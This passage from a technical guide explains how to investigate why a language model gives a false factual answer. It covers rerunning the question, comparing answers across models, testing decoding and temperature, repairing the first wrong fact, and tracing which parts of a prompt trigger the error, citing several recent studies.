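Changing the decoding rule might well remove the wrong birthday "15 June", so decoding is a source of that date, but not of the model's failure to give the right one. An investigator should therefore count how often the correct answer appears, as well as how often the original error returns. If "Canberra" appears in eight of ten reruns and "Sydney" in two, an unlucky draw is a good explanation for "Sydney". Ten different wrong birthdays would suggest a source other than an unlucky draw.

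Errors can have causes other than missing facts or bad luck. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered either 2 or 3, although the word has one D. The answers were unstable even though the question contained all the information needed.

### Questions with several right answers

Reruns can also vary when the model has made no mistake. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, contrast two medical questions. Insulin is the only correct answer when the question is which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks. But several drugs can treat type 2 diabetes, so a well-informed model asked to name one might answer metformin in one run and a sulfonylurea in the next.

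They separate the two kinds of variation with an equation. Let $p^*$ be the true distribution over valid answers and $p$ the model's distribution. Then

$$\underbrace{-\sum_i p^*_i \ln p_i}_{\text{total uncertainty}} = \underbrace{-\sum_i p^*_i \ln p^*_i}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\sum_i p^*_i \ln \frac{p^*_i}{p_i}}_{\text{model error}}$$

One of their questions asks for the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*. They estimate the true distribution as 67% Elsa and 33% Anna, based on how often each name appears in relevant Wikipedia text. A model that matches these proportions has an entropy of about 0.63 nats and no model error. Suppose the model is asked for Australia's capital and assigns 67% to Canberra and 33% to Sydney. The entropy is the same, but this question has no ambiguity, so the model error is $-\ln 0.67$, or about 0.40 nats.

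Tomov and colleagues prove that no calculation using only the model's answer distribution can tell the two situations apart. For any distribution $p$, the truth might be exactly $p$, and the model error would then be zero. Or the only correct answer might be the one the model gives the least probability. With $K$ possible answers, that probability is at most $1/K$, so the model error is at least $\ln K$. The reruns would look the same in both cases.

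In their experiments, semantic entropy ranked questions by model error with a score of 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, which they treat as having one right answer per question. Like AUROC, this score is 0.5 at chance. It fell to 0.52–0.59 and 0.57–0.67 on two sets of ambiguous questions. Part of the drop comes from their strict definition of error, which includes giving valid answers in the wrong proportions. An investigator who only wants to know whether an answer is false can ignore whether the model gives Elsa more often than Anna, but still needs to establish that the question has only one right answer before treating variation as a sign of error.

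### How far a rerun shifts the odds

A small Bayesian calculation shows what a rerun can contribute. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. Suppose that an error has one of five causes, all equally likely at the start, and that each cause would make the error stable with the probability in the second column. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{cause} \mid \text{stable}) = \frac{P(\text{stable} \mid \text{cause})\,P(\text{cause})}{\sum_j P(\text{stable} \mid \text{cause}_j)\,P(\text{cause}_j)}$$

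| Cause | Chance that the error is stable | Probability after a stable result | Probability after an unstable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False text in the training data | 0.90 | 31% | 5% |
| Misleading association | 0.80 | 27% | 10% |
| Misleading prompt | 0.90 | 31% | 5% |
| Missing knowledge | 0.30 | 10% | 34% |
| Unlucky sample | 0.05 | 2% | 46% |

Each cause started with a probability of 20%. A stable result nearly rules out an unlucky sample, but it leaves false text, a misleading association and a misleading prompt almost equally likely. False text and a misleading prompt are exactly equally likely because the example gives them the same chance of producing a stable error. An unstable result makes an unlucky sample the most likely cause, but its probability is still slightly below 50%.

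More reruns would not separate the leading causes, because a test can separate two causes only if they produce different results. A thousand samples would measure the repeat rate more precisely than ten, but if false text and a misleading association both lead the model to say "Sydney" 95% of the time, a more precise rate would not show which one was responsible.

The investigator's prior knowledge can matter more than the rerun. Suppose the prompt contains a long retrieved passage of doubtful quality, so the investigator starts with a 60% probability that the prompt is misleading and 10% for each of the other possible causes. A stable result raises the 60% only to about 72%. The calculation assumes a single cause, but in practice a misleading prompt may produce the error only because the weights already contain a strong association.

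### Asking a different model

An obvious next step is to ask another model the same question. If it answers correctly, the error seems to be peculiar to the first model. If both models make the same mistake, they may have learned it from the same text.

In an earlier version of their paper, Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The published version compares Qwen2.5-7B with five other models and reports overlaps between 5.4% and 28.7%, the highest with another Qwen model. These figures understate how often the models shared a mistake, because an error that the second model gave in 14 of 15 samples would not count.

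The low overlap makes a second model useful for detecting errors. The researchers fed each answer into another model, trained a classifier on that model's hidden states and combined its score with the original classifier's. On self-consistent errors, AUROC rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. The method requires access to the second model's internals and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

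*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) uses only model outputs. It compares how similar a model's answers are to each other with how similar they are to other models' answers. If one model always answers "Sydney" while the others always answer "Canberra", its own answers agree perfectly, but the gap between the two similarities is large. In tests on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the gap was larger for wrong answers than for right ones, even among the 5% of cases where a model's answers were most consistent. On a set of short factual questions, adding the gap to the ordinary measure of disagreement among a model's own answers raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

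The gains were smaller on TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to questions with several valid answers. Shared misconceptions could also reduce the gains, since models that repeat the same misconception give matching answers. The researchers acknowledge the general problem that comparing models with similar training data can make an answer look more certain than it should.

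Other studies found much more agreement on wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at pairs of models that both got a four-option question wrong. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time, but two closely related Llama models matched 97% of the time. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

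These results are compatible with Tan and colleagues' 9.6%, because the studies measured different things. Tan and colleagues counted all of the first model's stable errors, including those on questions the second model got right. The 87% figure covers only models that had already failed. A multiple-choice question also has only a few wrong answers, one of which may be especially attractive, while an open question has many.

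Choosing a model from another family helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge true and false claims. If the two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the probability that both accept it is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

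Using one kind of classifier on the models' activations, Gorbett and colleagues found average error correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. If each of two models accepts a fifth of false claims, both accept about 9.8% of them at the first correlation and 8.2% at the second. The measured rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, and with another kind of classifier it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Differences in accuracy between the models can easily outweigh the benefit of less correlated errors.

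Even a shared error doesn't identify a false document. Both models may have been trained on the same incorrect page, learned from accurate text that Sydney is the most prominent Australian city, or lacked the fact. In Sadi and colleagues' test of two 2.8-billion-parameter models trained on the same corpus, each answered only 3 of 200 obscure questions correctly, and both made factual errors on the same 182. Their wrong answers to those questions weren't necessarily identical, but the result shows how missing knowledge can make two models fail together. The comparison also gives both models the same prompt, so a misleading passage in it could cause both to make an error.

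A difference between models is also hard to interpret. Two models trained on the same false page can reproduce its error at different rates because they differ in size, tuning or architecture. If one model makes an error and another answers correctly, the investigator learns that the error isn't universal and has a reason to check it against a reliable reference, but the false page may still be in both training corpora.

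### Consistency is not a check against the world

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most uncertainty measures for language models are a form of clustering. Semantic entropy sorts answers into groups and measures how concentrated they are. Asking a model whether its own answer is true measures how well the answer fits the model's beliefs. Neither method checks the answer against anything outside the model, so both can give a low uncertainty score to a false answer that the model gives consistently. The two measures also disagree about which answers are uncertain. For one 32-billion-parameter model, the researchers compared the 10% of questions rated most uncertain by each measure, and only 8% of the questions on either list were on both.

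Inconsistent answers can be a useful warning of error even though consistency doesn't measure truth directly. Tomov and colleagues give a mathematical reason for this when a question has only one right answer. If no answer has more than a third of the model's probability, the correct answer can't either, so at least two-thirds of samples must be wrong. High consistency gives no equally firm guarantee of correctness. An answer that holds most of the probability is likely to be correct only if the model is accurate on most questions where it is confident.

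The experimental results fit this asymmetry. Ding found a modest positive correlation between agreement and correctness, from 0.20 to 0.59, in all twelve combinations of model, prompting method and benchmark. In Tan and colleagues' study, semantic entropy performed well on inconsistent errors, which still made up 68% of the largest Llama model's errors on TriviaQA.

Chen and colleagues respond that good average scores come mostly from easy cases and hide failures on confident errors, where users most need a warning. They propose testing how many errors a measure catches when it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of correct answers. That is a reasonable requirement for a safety filter. For an investigator explaining one false answer, instability across reruns is still a useful warning about the model's other answers on the same subject, but those answers need checking even when the reruns agree.

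## Testing whether decoding caused or spread the error

A decoding rule can contribute to a false answer in two ways. It can pick a false token when the model gave a true one more probability. It can also spread an earlier error, because ordinary decoding never removes a token. Once "Sydney" is in the answer, it is part of the context for every later word. An investigator can test whether decoding caused the error by reading the probabilities at the first wrong word, and whether it spread the error by replacing that word and letting the model continue.

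### Reading the probabilities at the first wrong word

The investigator finds the first false word in the answer and keeps the text before it. With an open model, they feed the prompt and this partial answer back in and read the probability of every candidate for the next token. Commercial interfaces often list only the few most probable tokens, if any. In that case, Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, recommend sampling many continuations and counting how often each next token appears. This works best if the investigator can supply the start of the answer, so that every sample begins at the same point. Pesaranghader and Li note that scoring the text with a separate open model takes less computation but measures that model's uncertainty instead of the original model's.

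The opening token of an answer is usually too early a place to look for the source of an error. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, reports a test that forced models to begin with each of their 20 most probable opening tokens. An instruction-tuned Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters gave its top opening token a probability of 0.995 and the twentieth about 0.0000003, yet it answered correctly almost equally often whichever one it began with. Even the first word of the wrong answer can be too early. If the correct birthplace is New Orleans and the model wrote "New York", both answers probably start with the token "New", so the comparison between them has to begin at the next token.

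Suppose the sampler drew "Sydney" when the probabilities were 0.6 for "Canberra" and 0.3 for "Sydney". Greedy decoding would have avoided the error, so decoding was a source of it. If the figures are the other way round, the network itself gave the false token the higher probability. The list may also show dozens of cities with a few percent each, which suggests that the model has no usable record of the answer. Drawing again from such a list is unlikely to help. *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (2025) found that, in reasoning tasks, every candidate token had a low chance of being correct where the model's confidence was low.

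On obscure questions, the correct token often doesn't have the highest score. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from PopQA, a dataset of facts about people, books and other subjects. On 72% to 85% of the questions, depending on the model, the first token of the reference answer did not have the highest score among tokens containing letters or digits.

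The researchers then edited the models' final internal state to raise the score of the true first token to a level typical of successful answers. In the failed cases, the models began correctly 83% to 93% of the time, but the full answer was correct only 30.5% to 38.0% of the time. An investigator who forces the true first token should therefore read the whole continuation before concluding that the model had the answer.

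### Why whole answers can rank differently from first tokens

The probability of a whole answer $a$ to a question $q$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which doesn't always produce the most probable sequence. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inside-Out* that a model can therefore generate a wrong answer even though it gives a correct one a higher overall probability.

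*Nash Equilibrium Text* (Jafari, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model. When asked which famous city is the capital of Spain, the model produced "The city of Barcelona is the capital of Spain" under greedy decoding. The same sentence with "Madrid" was 1.26 times as probable. "Barcelona" was more probable than "Madrid" at that point in the sentence, but the words that followed were more probable after "Madrid", and left-to-right decoding could not go back and change the city. The researchers caution that more probable text is not necessarily more accurate.

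Different wordings of an answer also divide its probability between them. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe how strings such as "computer" and "PC" compete even when they mean the same thing. An invented case shows how this can mislead an investigator who looks only at first tokens:

| First token | Rest of the answer | Probability of the whole answer | City named |
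|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" (0.40) | None | 0.400 | Sydney |
| "Canberra" (0.35) | None | 0.350 | Canberra |
| "The" (0.25) | "capital is Canberra" (0.90) | 0.225 | Canberra |
| "The" (0.25) | "capital is Sydney" (0.10) | 0.025 | Sydney |

"Sydney" is the most probable first token and the most probable complete string, so greedy decoding always gives the false answer. The two wordings that name Canberra have a combined probability of 0.575, against 0.425 for Sydney, so sampling at temperature 1 gives the true answer 57.5% of the time. If the choice after "The" depends on a single token, lowering the temperature reduces the share of true answers to about 53% at 0.5 and 38% at 0.2. Greedy decoding is therefore a source of the error in this example, and more randomness makes the model more accurate.

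*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) offers a quick check designed for multiple-choice questions. If the combined probability of other wordings is smaller than the gap between the top two listed answers, counting those wordings can't change which answer is most probable. In the table, the wordings that start with "The" have a combined probability of 0.25 and the gap between the one-word answers is only 0.05, so the investigator has to add up the probabilities of each answer's wordings.

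Because each extra token can only lower the product, researchers sometimes take its $n$th root to compare answers of different lengths. This score can help rank candidates, but it isn't the probability that the model will produce them. If "The capital is Canberra" has four tokens, its adjusted score is $0.225^{1/4}$, or about 0.69, well above the 0.40 for "Sydney", yet the model would write the longer answer only about half as often. To find out whether decoding was at fault, an investigator needs the unadjusted total probability of each answer across all its wordings. Nobody can list every wording, but an investigator can estimate these totals by sampling at temperature 1 without cutoffs and grouping the answers by meaning.

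### Changing one setting at a time

A more direct test is to change the decoding rule and see whether the error goes away. The investigator keeps the model version and prompt fixed, turns off every cutoff that excludes unlikely tokens, and varies only the temperature. They then restore the original temperature and vary one cutoff at a time, drawing a separate batch of samples for each setting tested in either step.

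*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) describes the main cutoffs. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches $p$. Min-p sets its cutoff relative to the most probable token, so a setting of 0.05 drops any token less than a twentieth as probable as that one.

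With top-p and min-p, which tokens remain can depend on whether the program applies the temperature before or after the cutoff. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.65, 0.27 and 0.08, and top-p is set to 0.9. If the cutoff comes first, the third token is dropped. If the program first applies a temperature of 2, the probabilities become 0.50, 0.32 and 0.18, and all three tokens stay. By default, llama.cpp applies the cutoff first, but other programs may not, so an investigator should record the order along with the settings.

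Typical cutoffs remove only low-probability tokens. If "Canberra" has a probability of 0.73 and "Sydney" 0.27, "Sydney" remains available under top-k at 40, top-p at 0.95 and min-p at 0.05, all settings that La Rosa tested. A cutoff is more likely to prevent an error that began with a very improbable token.

An investigator can reasonably blame decoding for the failure to give the true answer if the true answer, counting all its wordings, has more probability than the false one, and if changing only the decoding rule makes the true answer appear much more often. It isn't enough for the original error to disappear, because a different false answer may replace it. An investigator who has tried many settings should also repeat the best one with fresh samples, since it may have looked good by luck.

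For many errors, no ordinary decoding setting will pass this test. Gekhman and colleagues had models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer each of about 1,700 questions 1,000 times at temperature 1. On 56% of the questions, every answer was wrong. If a correct answer doesn't appear in 1,000 independent samples, we can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 0.3%.

### What studies of sampling rules found

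*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) cites work from 2020 and 2022 in which choosing the temperature and nucleus cutoff meant trading factual accuracy against variety. Renze and Guven (2024), however, found that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 made no difference to accuracy on multiple-choice problems.

La Rosa tested thirteen open models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 on grade-school mathematics and a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects, with 50 questions from each. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on the multiple-choice test, and the other seven lost at most 10. In those six models, the share of outputs that hit the length limit or never stated a usable answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share of completed but wrong answers did not rise. In a blind check of sampled outputs, every Llama 3.1 text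 that hit the length limit at temperature 1.3 was incoherent.

At temperature 1.3, every cutoff improved accuracy on the fragile models, where this collapse occurred. On six models that kept their accuracy, none clearly beat plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0, and the largest observed gain was 3.3 points. La Rosa used too few questions to rule out gains of up to 9 points. The tasks also required chains of reasoning, so the results are an imperfect guide to errors in recalling a single fact.

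Fastowski and colleagues tested the effect of temperature on factual answers of up to five tokens. For each question, they recorded the first temperature at which fewer than half of the model's samples were correct. Answers that began with higher entropy tended to fail at lower temperatures, but the correlation was only about −0.48 on average for most models. An investigator therefore can't reliably predict from the original token probabilities the temperature at which an answer will fail.

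Greedy decoding may have a small advantage on average. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 34% for greedy decoding on questions about images, compared with 35% and 38% for two sampling methods that use cutoffs. Most of these studies found only small differences at ordinary settings, though the decoding rule could still explain a particular error.

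### How an early error might spread

In pretraining, a model predicts each token from the real text that came before it. When it answers a question, it predicts from its own earlier output, which may contain mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Researchers have tried to reduce it since at least 2015, when scheduled sampling began mixing the model's own predictions into its training context. Sadi and colleagues cite research linking exposure bias to hallucination in machine translation, but also a study in which models partly recovered from deliberately inserted errors.

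Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, argued that models sometimes make false claims to stay consistent with an earlier mistake, even when they could recognise those claims as false. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. ChatGPT and GPT-4 answered "yes" or "no" in their first token more than 95% of the time, often wrongly, and then tried to justify the answer. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 was not prime and gave its factors as 13 × 745, which is actually 9685.

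The researchers then asked each model, in a new session, whether its false claims were true. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Since every claim in this test was false, a general tendency to answer "no" would also have raised these figures. The original questions were also unusually likely to produce the effect, because they required several steps of reasoning, the models answered before doing any, and a wrong answer was almost impossible to justify without a false claim.

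Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.6 or 0.9 left the error rates similarly high. Zhang and colleagues argued that top-k and nucleus sampling wouldn't help either, because they only narrow the choice of opening token. Beam search, which keeps several partial answers and compares them as they grow, might help, but Zhang's team could not test it through OpenAI's interface. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced errors sharply. The models then answered every senator question correctly, and their error rate fell to 10% or less on prime numbers and 30% or less on flights.

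In biographies, an early mistake may have little effect on what follows. For *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues put a false detail in the first sentence of biographies written by GPT-4o and had the model write the rest. In one example, they moved Harrison Ford's birth date by a year and a day. The accuracy of the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and the accuracy of everything after the first sentence rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%. Longer biographies did contain a higher share of errors, but the researchers attribute this mainly to the model running out of facts it knows well. A wrong birth date also has little bearing on later sentences about someone's films, whereas a false claim that a number is "not prime" can only be supported with a false factor.

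Chakrabarti found a stronger association in long answers from Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71. Part of this increase comes from a lower baseline, since the rate of unsupported claims after a supported one was 0.29 in the larger model and 0.74 in the smaller. But the absolute gap also widened, from about 6 percentage points to 21.

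These ratios don't prove that one error caused the next. An answer may have reached a topic the model knows poorly, and excluding answers that were entirely right or entirely wrong only partly controls for this. Chakrabarti therefore also intervened during generation, using a stronger model to identify risky tokens and adjust their probabilities. This cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. Different token choices can therefore prevent later errors, but the stronger model may have supplied information that the original model lacked.

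### Replacing the first wrong fact

Sadi and colleagues tested the spread of errors with prefix repair, which replaces the first wrong fact in an answer and lets the model continue from there. They ran GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B at temperature 0 on 200 questions from SimpleQA, a dataset of short and often obscure factual questions. Of the 600 responses, 128 stated a wrong fact and then added at least one claim that built on it. The researchers removed 17 in which the model hedged or refused, leaving 111, of which 72 were from ALLaM.

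For each answer, the researchers compared the original continuation with continuations that followed the true fact and a different wrong fact. They also asked the question again on its own. In one example, they asked who developed Japan's first arc lamp. GPT-OSS-120B named the wrong engineer, then added an employer and a city where he had demonstrated the lamp. The researchers replaced his name with the correct one, Ichisuke Fujioka, and separately with a plausible but wrong one, "Shoichi Tanaka".

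Two annotators, who did not know which version they were reading, counted later claims that the reference contradicted or did not support. The researchers excluded refusals from the comparisons because a refusal contains no claims to check.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Original continuation against true fact (106 answers) | The share with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1% |
| True fact against different wrong fact (97 answers) | 45.4% and 39.2% had a later error (p = 0.38) |
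| Question asked on its own (111 answers) | The model gave the correct answer in 2 cases |

The fall of 44 percentage points exceeded the 20-point threshold that the researchers had set before scoring. The average number of later errors also fell, from 1.70 to 0.75 per answer. Shorter answers can't explain either fall, since the median continuation was 28 words after the true fact and 29 in the original. Without the other two tests, the result would seem to support the simple explanation that the model had learned the correct information but its own early mistake kept it from using it.

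The true fact worked no better than another falsehood, contrary to what that explanation predicts. The two replacements led to different outcomes in 32 of the 97 answers. The true fact alone prevented later errors in 13, and the wrong fact alone in 19. If both were equally effective, a split at least this uneven would occur 38% of the time. The sample is too small to prove that they are equally effective, but the upper end of a rough 95% interval for the true fact's advantage is about 5 percentage points.

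If the story is right, a model should also answer correctly when nothing has misled it. The models answered only 2 of the 111 questions correctly on their own, and ALLaM gave both correct answers. Inserting the true fact removed every later error in 50 answers, but the model could give that fact on its own in only one of them. The first error in nearly all these answers therefore probably came from missing knowledge, not from the suppression of a known truth.

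The original wrong fact still influenced what came next, since replacing it with almost any other name changed the continuation. Sadi and colleagues offer two explanations that their design can't separate. The replacement may break a chain of false details that depended on the original fact, or the model may have invented the later claims independently and happened to do so less often after a new name. The researchers also kept only answers in which the model had already built on its mistake, so a fresh continuation might contain fewer errors by chance. Sampling several continuations from the original wrong fact would help test this.

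The choice of questions limits how far the finding extends. SimpleQA supplied plenty of errors, but on subjects these models rarely had correct information about, so the experiment had little chance of detecting cases where a model had the correct information and failed to use it. Zhang and colleagues chose problems on which models could often reject their own false claims, and suppression may still occur on such problems. In the 14 Qwen answers available for comparison, 3 had later errors after the true fact and 7 after the wrong one, but 14 answers are too few to establish a difference.

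To blame the spread of an error on decoding in this stronger sense, an investigator would need questions that the model reliably answers correctly when asked separately, including questions about the later claims. Repeated continuations from the original mistake should keep producing later errors. Inserting the true fact instead should remove most of them, while inserting a different falsehood should leave most in place. For example, if later errors appeared in 90 of 100 answers after the original mistake, 85 after another falsehood and 20 after the true fact, that would be strong evidence that decoding spread the error. Sadi and colleagues use a looser rule, requiring only a successful repair and a correct answer to the question when asked separately, yet they attribute only 1 of their 111 errors to the model's commitment to an early mistake.

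## Changing the prompt to find what triggers the error

An investigator can test whether an error depends on something in the prompt by changing one part of it, drawing a new batch of answers and checking whether the same false answer returns. A rerun can't show this because it keeps the prompt fixed. The test needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on commercial models. It can identify the words that trigger an error and sometimes points to a pattern in the training data that explains their effect.

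### Five changes to try by hand

For each change, the investigator keeps the model version and sampling settings fixed and compares how often the error appears before and after. In small batches, the two rates can differ by chance. Suppose "Sydney" appears in nine of ten answers to the original prompt and six of ten answers to the altered one. Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison of two proportions, gives p = 0.30, so chance could easily explain the difference. A fall from nine to three gives p = 0.02. But someone who tries 20 changes that have no effect on the error rate has up to a one-in-three chance of at least one result that extreme, so a promising result is worth repeating with fresh samples.

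| Change | If the error persists | If the error mostly disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a retrieved passage | The model doesn't need this passage to make the error | The passage contributed |
| Remove earlier turns of the conversation | The model doesn't need the conversation to make the error | Something in the conversation contributed |
| Ask only the bare question | The model doesn't need the rest of the prompt to make the error | Some other part of the prompt contributed |
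| Reword the question | The error doesn't depend on the exact wording | Some feature of the original wording contributed |
| Ask the same question about another country | The model may be following a general pattern, such as naming the largest city | The error may be specific to Australia |

Several retrieved passages may contain the same false claim, so the investigator should also remove them all and then add each one back on its own. Five passages have only 32 possible combinations, so testing each combination ten times would take 320 runs.

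A passage can also contribute to an error without being false. Li, Han and colleagues report in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* that models can give false answers from tables and graphs that contain enough information to answer correctly. To check whether the model is copying a claim, the investigator can change only that claim, for instance from "Sydney" to "Perth" in a travel page. Models readily adopt false statements planted in a prompt, and an answer of "Perth" would show that the claim controls the answer. If the model still answers "Sydney", the error probably depends on something else in the passage or on the weights.

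Earlier turns matter because they include the model's own answers. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* that a false premise or a repeated wrong answer strengthens the prompt's association with the error. Before deleting the earlier turns, the investigator has to rewrite the last question so that it makes sense alone. For example, "And what is its capital?" no longer refers to Australia once the turn that mentioned the country is gone.

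The model may answer the bare question in three ways. If it answers "Canberra", it can produce the fact, so missing knowledge is not the main problem. If it answers "Melbourne", the deleted text influenced which false answer appeared but may not explain why the model failed to give the true one. If it still answers "Sydney", the error doesn't depend on the deleted text, but the investigator can't tell whether the model learned it from false pages, picked up a misleading association or guessed.

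A paraphrase should keep the names and the meaning and change everything else. Some questions invite an error by assuming something false, and a paraphrase should keep or remove that assumption deliberately. For example, HALoGEN, a benchmark of prompts for studying hallucinations, includes a request for two continents whose names contain the letter "v", and there are none. "Why did Australia choose Sydney as its capital?" also contains a false assumption, so it tests something different from "What is Australia's capital?" If the model still answers "Sydney" to every neutral wording, the error is probably tied to Australia rather than to the phrasing, but either false text or a misleading association could cause this.

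Swapping the entity works best when the suspected pattern predicts a false answer. France is a poor choice for testing whether a model always names the largest city as the capital, because Paris is both. Canada, Turkey and Nigeria are better, since their largest cities, Toronto, Istanbul and Lagos, aren't capitals. If the model gives all three as capitals, false pages about Australia can't be the whole explanation. If it errs only on Australia, those pages could be the cause, but so could Sydney's unusual fame.

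Names can trigger errors in the same way. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the model OLMo-7B wrongly said that Marie Alexandrine Becker was born in France. When given the name "Marie Perrineau" instead, it again described someone born in France. The model may have been responding to a French-sounding name rather than to anything it had learned about Becker.

### Searching for triggers automatically

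Tests by hand depend on the investigator guessing which words matter, and the trigger may be a combination of words scattered through the prompt. Sun and colleagues developed subsequence association tracing to search for such combinations. A subsequence is any selection of tokens in their original order, whether or not they are next to each other. If $\tilde{s}$ is a subsequence of the prompt and $\tilde{o}$ is the false phrase, their association score is

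$$\Psi(\tilde{o}, \tilde{s}) = \log \frac{P(\tilde{o} \text{ in the output} \mid \tilde{s} \text{ in the prompt})}{P(\tilde{o} \text{ in the output})}$$

Suppose the false phrase appears in 5% of all outputs, but in 40% of those whose prompt contains the subsequence. The score is then $\ln 8$, or about 2.08. A score of zero means no association, and a negative score means the false phrase is less common when the subsequence is present.

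A strong association can make a wrong answer more likely even when the prompt gives no logical support for it. When Sun and colleagues gave OLMo-7B text about a successful singer born in New York, it produced the names of singers born elsewhere. Adding a sentence that the singer had never watched *The Lion King* made "Elton John" more likely. John wrote songs for the film, but the added sentence was no evidence that he was the singer.

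Calculating the score exactly would require every prompt that people might write, so the researchers estimate it from 512 altered versions of the original. They replace randomly chosen tokens with others drawn from those with the most similar embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. "Born" might become "died" or "founded", and "before" might become "after". Sun and colleagues avoided using another language model to fill the gaps because its predictable completions would limit the variety. For example, BERT might complete "ap" with "ple" every time. The developer's standing instructions stay the same, so the search can't find a trigger there.

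The model answers each altered prompt, and the procedure records whether the false phrase appears anywhere in the output. Scoring every subsequence would take too long, since a 30-token prompt has more than a billion. The researchers use beam search instead. It scores each token on its own, keeps the best 20, extends each by one more token from the prompt, and again keeps the best 20. It repeats this until the subsequences reach a maximum length or the scores stop improving, then returns the best subsequence of each length.

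Long triggers are harder to score because fewer altered prompts contain them. If the procedure replaced half the tokens, a given ten-token subsequence would remain intact in about one prompt in 1,000, so a set of 512 prompts would probably not contain it. If it replaced a tenth of the tokens, the subsequence would remain intact in about a third of the prompts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also favours candidates that scored well by chance, so an investigator should test the winning trigger on new prompts.

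### An address that calls up the wrong paper

In the clearest example, Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o, without web search, to summarise a paper on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers. They gave the paper's address, which contained a number beginning with "1410". GPT-4o described a different paper, "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", a famous paper on training neural networks. The tracing procedure picked out fragments of the address, including "ar", "xiv", "/pdf", "141" and "0", but none of the words in the request for a summary.

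The researchers then put these fragments into unrelated text. One prompt was a jumble of words in several languages, and another described a cat jumping over the moon. Each contained a similar address with some of the digits changed, and GPT-4o named the Adam paper every time. The error therefore did not require a request for a summary.

The example also suggests where the association came from. Adam appeared in December 2014, and arXiv numbers from that period begin with the year and month, so the number in the paper's address also starts with "141". Researchers cite the paper often, and many accurate pages probably contain both its title and its address. A model that learned a loose link between such addresses and Adam could make this error without having read any false statements. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because GPT-4o's training corpus is closed.

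### How well the triggers work in new prompts

For a larger test, Sun and colleagues used seven kinds of HALoGEN prompts, including biographies, programming problems and questions about prime numbers. From each kind, they took the 100 prompts with the most frequently repeated false phrases. The results therefore apply only to errors that were already fairly stable.

For each error, the researchers kept a trigger half as long as the original prompt and surrounded it with new text. They produced this text in four ways: with BERT, with random tokens, by asking GPT-4o-mini to fill in blanks, and by asking ChatGPT to write a sentence around the trigger. They made 25 prompts each way and measured how often the model repeated the false phrase. The table compares the average percentages with those for four methods that score each token's importance in the original prompt.

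| Method | Llama-70B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Subsequence association tracing | 46.5 | 42.5 |
| Attention weights | 19.8 | 24.0 |
| Gradient SHAP, which uses gradients | 19.2 | 27.5 |
| LIME, which uses random deletions | 15.9 | 19.1 |
| ReAgent, which uses token replacements | Did not finish | 23.7 |

The tracing method clearly finds better triggers by this measure, but it has an advantage because it searches for subsequences that reproduce the false phrase in varied prompts. The other methods estimate which tokens mattered in one prompt. A token could matter in that prompt without having the same effect in others, so a low score doesn't prove that a method misidentified the cause of the original error.

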